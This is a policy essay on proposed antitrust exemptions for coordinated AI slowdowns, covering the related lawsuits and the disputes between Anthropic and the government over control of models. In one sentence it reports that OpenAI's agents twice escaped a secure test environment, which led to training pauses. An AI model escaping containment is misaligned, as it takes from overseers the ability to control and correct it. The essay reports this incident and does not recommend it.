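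Both amendments state that the information-sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but neither applies that list to the clause on agreed delays, where the temptation to collude is probably greater. A court might still punish such conduct because it would serve a purpose other than the clause's, but applying the list to both clauses would be the simplest fix.

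Latta's version gives the government more control. The companies would have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well, and either agency could ask a court to stop the cooperation. The exemption would end if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. This protects the public better, but the companies could not be sure that the exemption would last as long as the pause. The notices would be confidential, so customers might never learn that their supplier had agreed to hold back a model. The Tunney Act, by contrast, requires the government to publish a settlement before it takes effect.

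None of this would have created a monopoly like AT&T. The exemption covers "2 or more" companies, so a developer acting alone would not benefit, and a newcomer could still compete with the companies that did. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let AT&T absorb its competitors, with a regulator's approval for each purchase. The 2026 amendments would keep competitors separate and require notice but not approval. They also require no safety work in return, so companies could agree to wait and then do nothing useful with the time.

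The antitrust exemption came close to passing in the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in that bill earlier in the year. On July 23, members introduced separate bills in both chambers, which went to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026; PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). No exemption was in force by mid-September, and antitrust specialists were still debating in mid-November whether there should be one.

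### Permission or regulation?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the request famous in an essay on September 12. He called for the whole industry to slow down and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

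Amodei also wants binding rules, like the aviation-style testing Anthropic has proposed. He denies that these rules would favour established companies.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" together, because the rules would keep newcomers out while the exemption would let established companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

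Whether Amodei or Ferguson is right about newcomers depends mostly on whom the rules cover. Amodei's denial is hard to believe if they cover every developer. If certifying a model costs $20 million, that is 0.03 percent of revenue for a developer with $65 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up with $100 million, which would be a formidable barrier. His denial is plausible if the rules have a threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion in yearly research spending, because the start-up would pay nothing until it was a very large company.

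The two requests also look less alike than Ferguson suggests. If a regulator orders every developer to spend three months testing a model, the developers don't have to agree on anything, so they need no exemption. The exemption matters when there is no such rule. A company that sincerely fears a race could want either the rule or the exemption.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao oppose the exemption outright and call the request for it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They don't reject safety talks, though, and they set out a way to organise them until Washington provides better leadership.

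Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also wanted talks without an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarises their anonymous answers. One would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. Several thought existing law was enough, and the most common answer was that the agencies should explain how they would apply it. One contributor said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", which is a fair description of AT&T's rule on foreign attachments. Another thought regulation in advance was better, because the leading developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to protect the public.

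One disagreement was about whether a court may weigh safety against lost competition. In 1978 professional engineers defended their rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court refused to accept as a defence that competition itself was unsafe. One of the Chamber's contributors cited that case as a reason to doubt that judges could balance lost competition against safer AI. If that reading is right, ordinary antitrust law handles joint testing fairly well but gives little help to companies that agree to slow down.

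The agencies had started to consider new guidance before any of this. From February to April 2026, they asked for public comments on cooperation between competitors (Abbott, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2026). In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but no unlawful sharing of information (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

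### Four subscribers go to court

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and ask for an injunction and triple damages.

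The plaintiffs' complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, which would make the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how the complaint uses the waiver request against the companies. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for permission showed he knew the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait for it showed OpenAI intended to go ahead.

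The plaintiffs' lead lawyer objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-making companies. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Companies may generally make such requests together, even when the rules would limit competition.

The best evidence for the plaintiffs may be a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and executives can praise the same essay independently. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, even though nobody can observe the better model they might have had.

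Even a doubtful antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating because the damages add up quickly. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months, the total loss would be $240 million, and triple damages would be $720 million. Under American antitrust law, the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

Agency guidance would not remove this risk. The Justice Department can tell a company in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could have sued anyway. The Kingsbury letter had a similar weakness, since the next Attorney General soon read it differently. The Chamber's contributors may be right that guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but it also protects the companies less.

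Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. For example, federal law limits antitrust damages against registered joint research ventures to actual losses. That would help companies build a shared test, but an agreement to hold back products probably wouldn't qualify.

States might also help, according to an essay in ProMarket's *Big Tech* section. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has let states replace competition with regulation, and it now requires the state to have a clear policy and actively supervise the companies. State telephone commissions replaced competition in much the same way. To oversee an AI slowdown, a state would need officials who could judge whether it was still necessary, and few states have them.

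### Could each side trust the other?

Anthropic's experience in 2026 would worry any company considering a long-term bargain with Washington. The order that took its models offline came ten days after the president set up a voluntary system for vetting models. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lawmakers from both parties asked what the order's legal basis was, and a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued. The government backed down within weeks, so the pressure had some effect.

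The Pentagon dispute is more serious because it began with a disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for criticising the Pentagon in the press, and it won a preliminary ruling in March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*.

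In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. But on September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could, during a war, change or restrict a model the army depends on. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer with safety duties needs that ability to correct faults, block misuse and withdraw a dangerous version. A bargain would have to specify who decides when the company may do these things to a model the government is using. Otherwise the company could be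 punished for fulfilling its safety duties.

A change of officials could also change the deal. In September 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward defended political appointees' role in antitrust enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360, *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). Voters can at least hold appointees to account through the president, but a company that settles with one set of appointees has no assurance that the next will keep the deal. The public also has to worry that a well-connected company will get easy terms, as AT&T did from Brownell.

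The law gives companies some protection when the government breaks its promises. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The ruling came seven years after the change and did not restore the old rules. A developer could therefore bargain for compensation in case Congress later changed the terms, but it could not stop Congress from changing them.

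The developers' own promises are even easier to break. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Because these delays cost the companies money, they are better evidence of good faith than a statement of principles. But each company can end its pause whenever it likes. If Anthropic's commitments for computing power come to about $100 billion a year, six weeks costs it more than $11 billion whether or not it has a new model to sell.

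The delays are also short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A company can keep a promise that small without much enforcement, but nobody knows whether it would keep one that meant losing the lead.

### How long should the deal last?

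American officials rewrote the main terms of the telephone bargain in 1913, 1921, 1934, 1956 and 1982, so each version lasted eight to twenty-six years. The government imposed and withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, call the general difficulty the "pacing problem", in which technology often changes faster than laws and regulators can adapt.

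The courts would be too slow to keep the terms up to date. Judge Greene took about seven months to approve AT&T's settlement after the two sides announced it. In December 2026, the best open-weight developer was 93 days behind the leading model. At that lag, it could match today's leading model and then its successor within seven months. A decree that named particular models or tests would be out of date before it took effect.

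Congress could instead fix the procedure in a statute and let a regulator change the tests. The statute would set deadlines, the right to appeal and the grounds for blocking a release, and the regulator would decide every few months which tests a model had to pass. This seems the most practical arrangement, but it makes the bargain less certain for the developer, because the regulator could later make the duties so expensive that the protection would no longer be worth having.

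The problem of providing lasting assurances is easier to solve for AI than it was for telephones, because AI equipment is replaced sooner. AT&T wanted assurances that lasted for decades because it was paying for switches and cables over twenty years. A developer that writes off its computers over four years could plan around a promise of about that length.

A licence that had to be renewed every two years would be riskier for the developer. If the developer bought $100 billion of computers at the start, it would still have $50 billion to write off at the first renewal. It would probably ask the government to cover any loss if the licence wasn't renewed. If officials agreed, taking the licence away from an unsafe company could cost taxpayers billions of dollars, but if they refused, the company would have good reason to reject the bargain.
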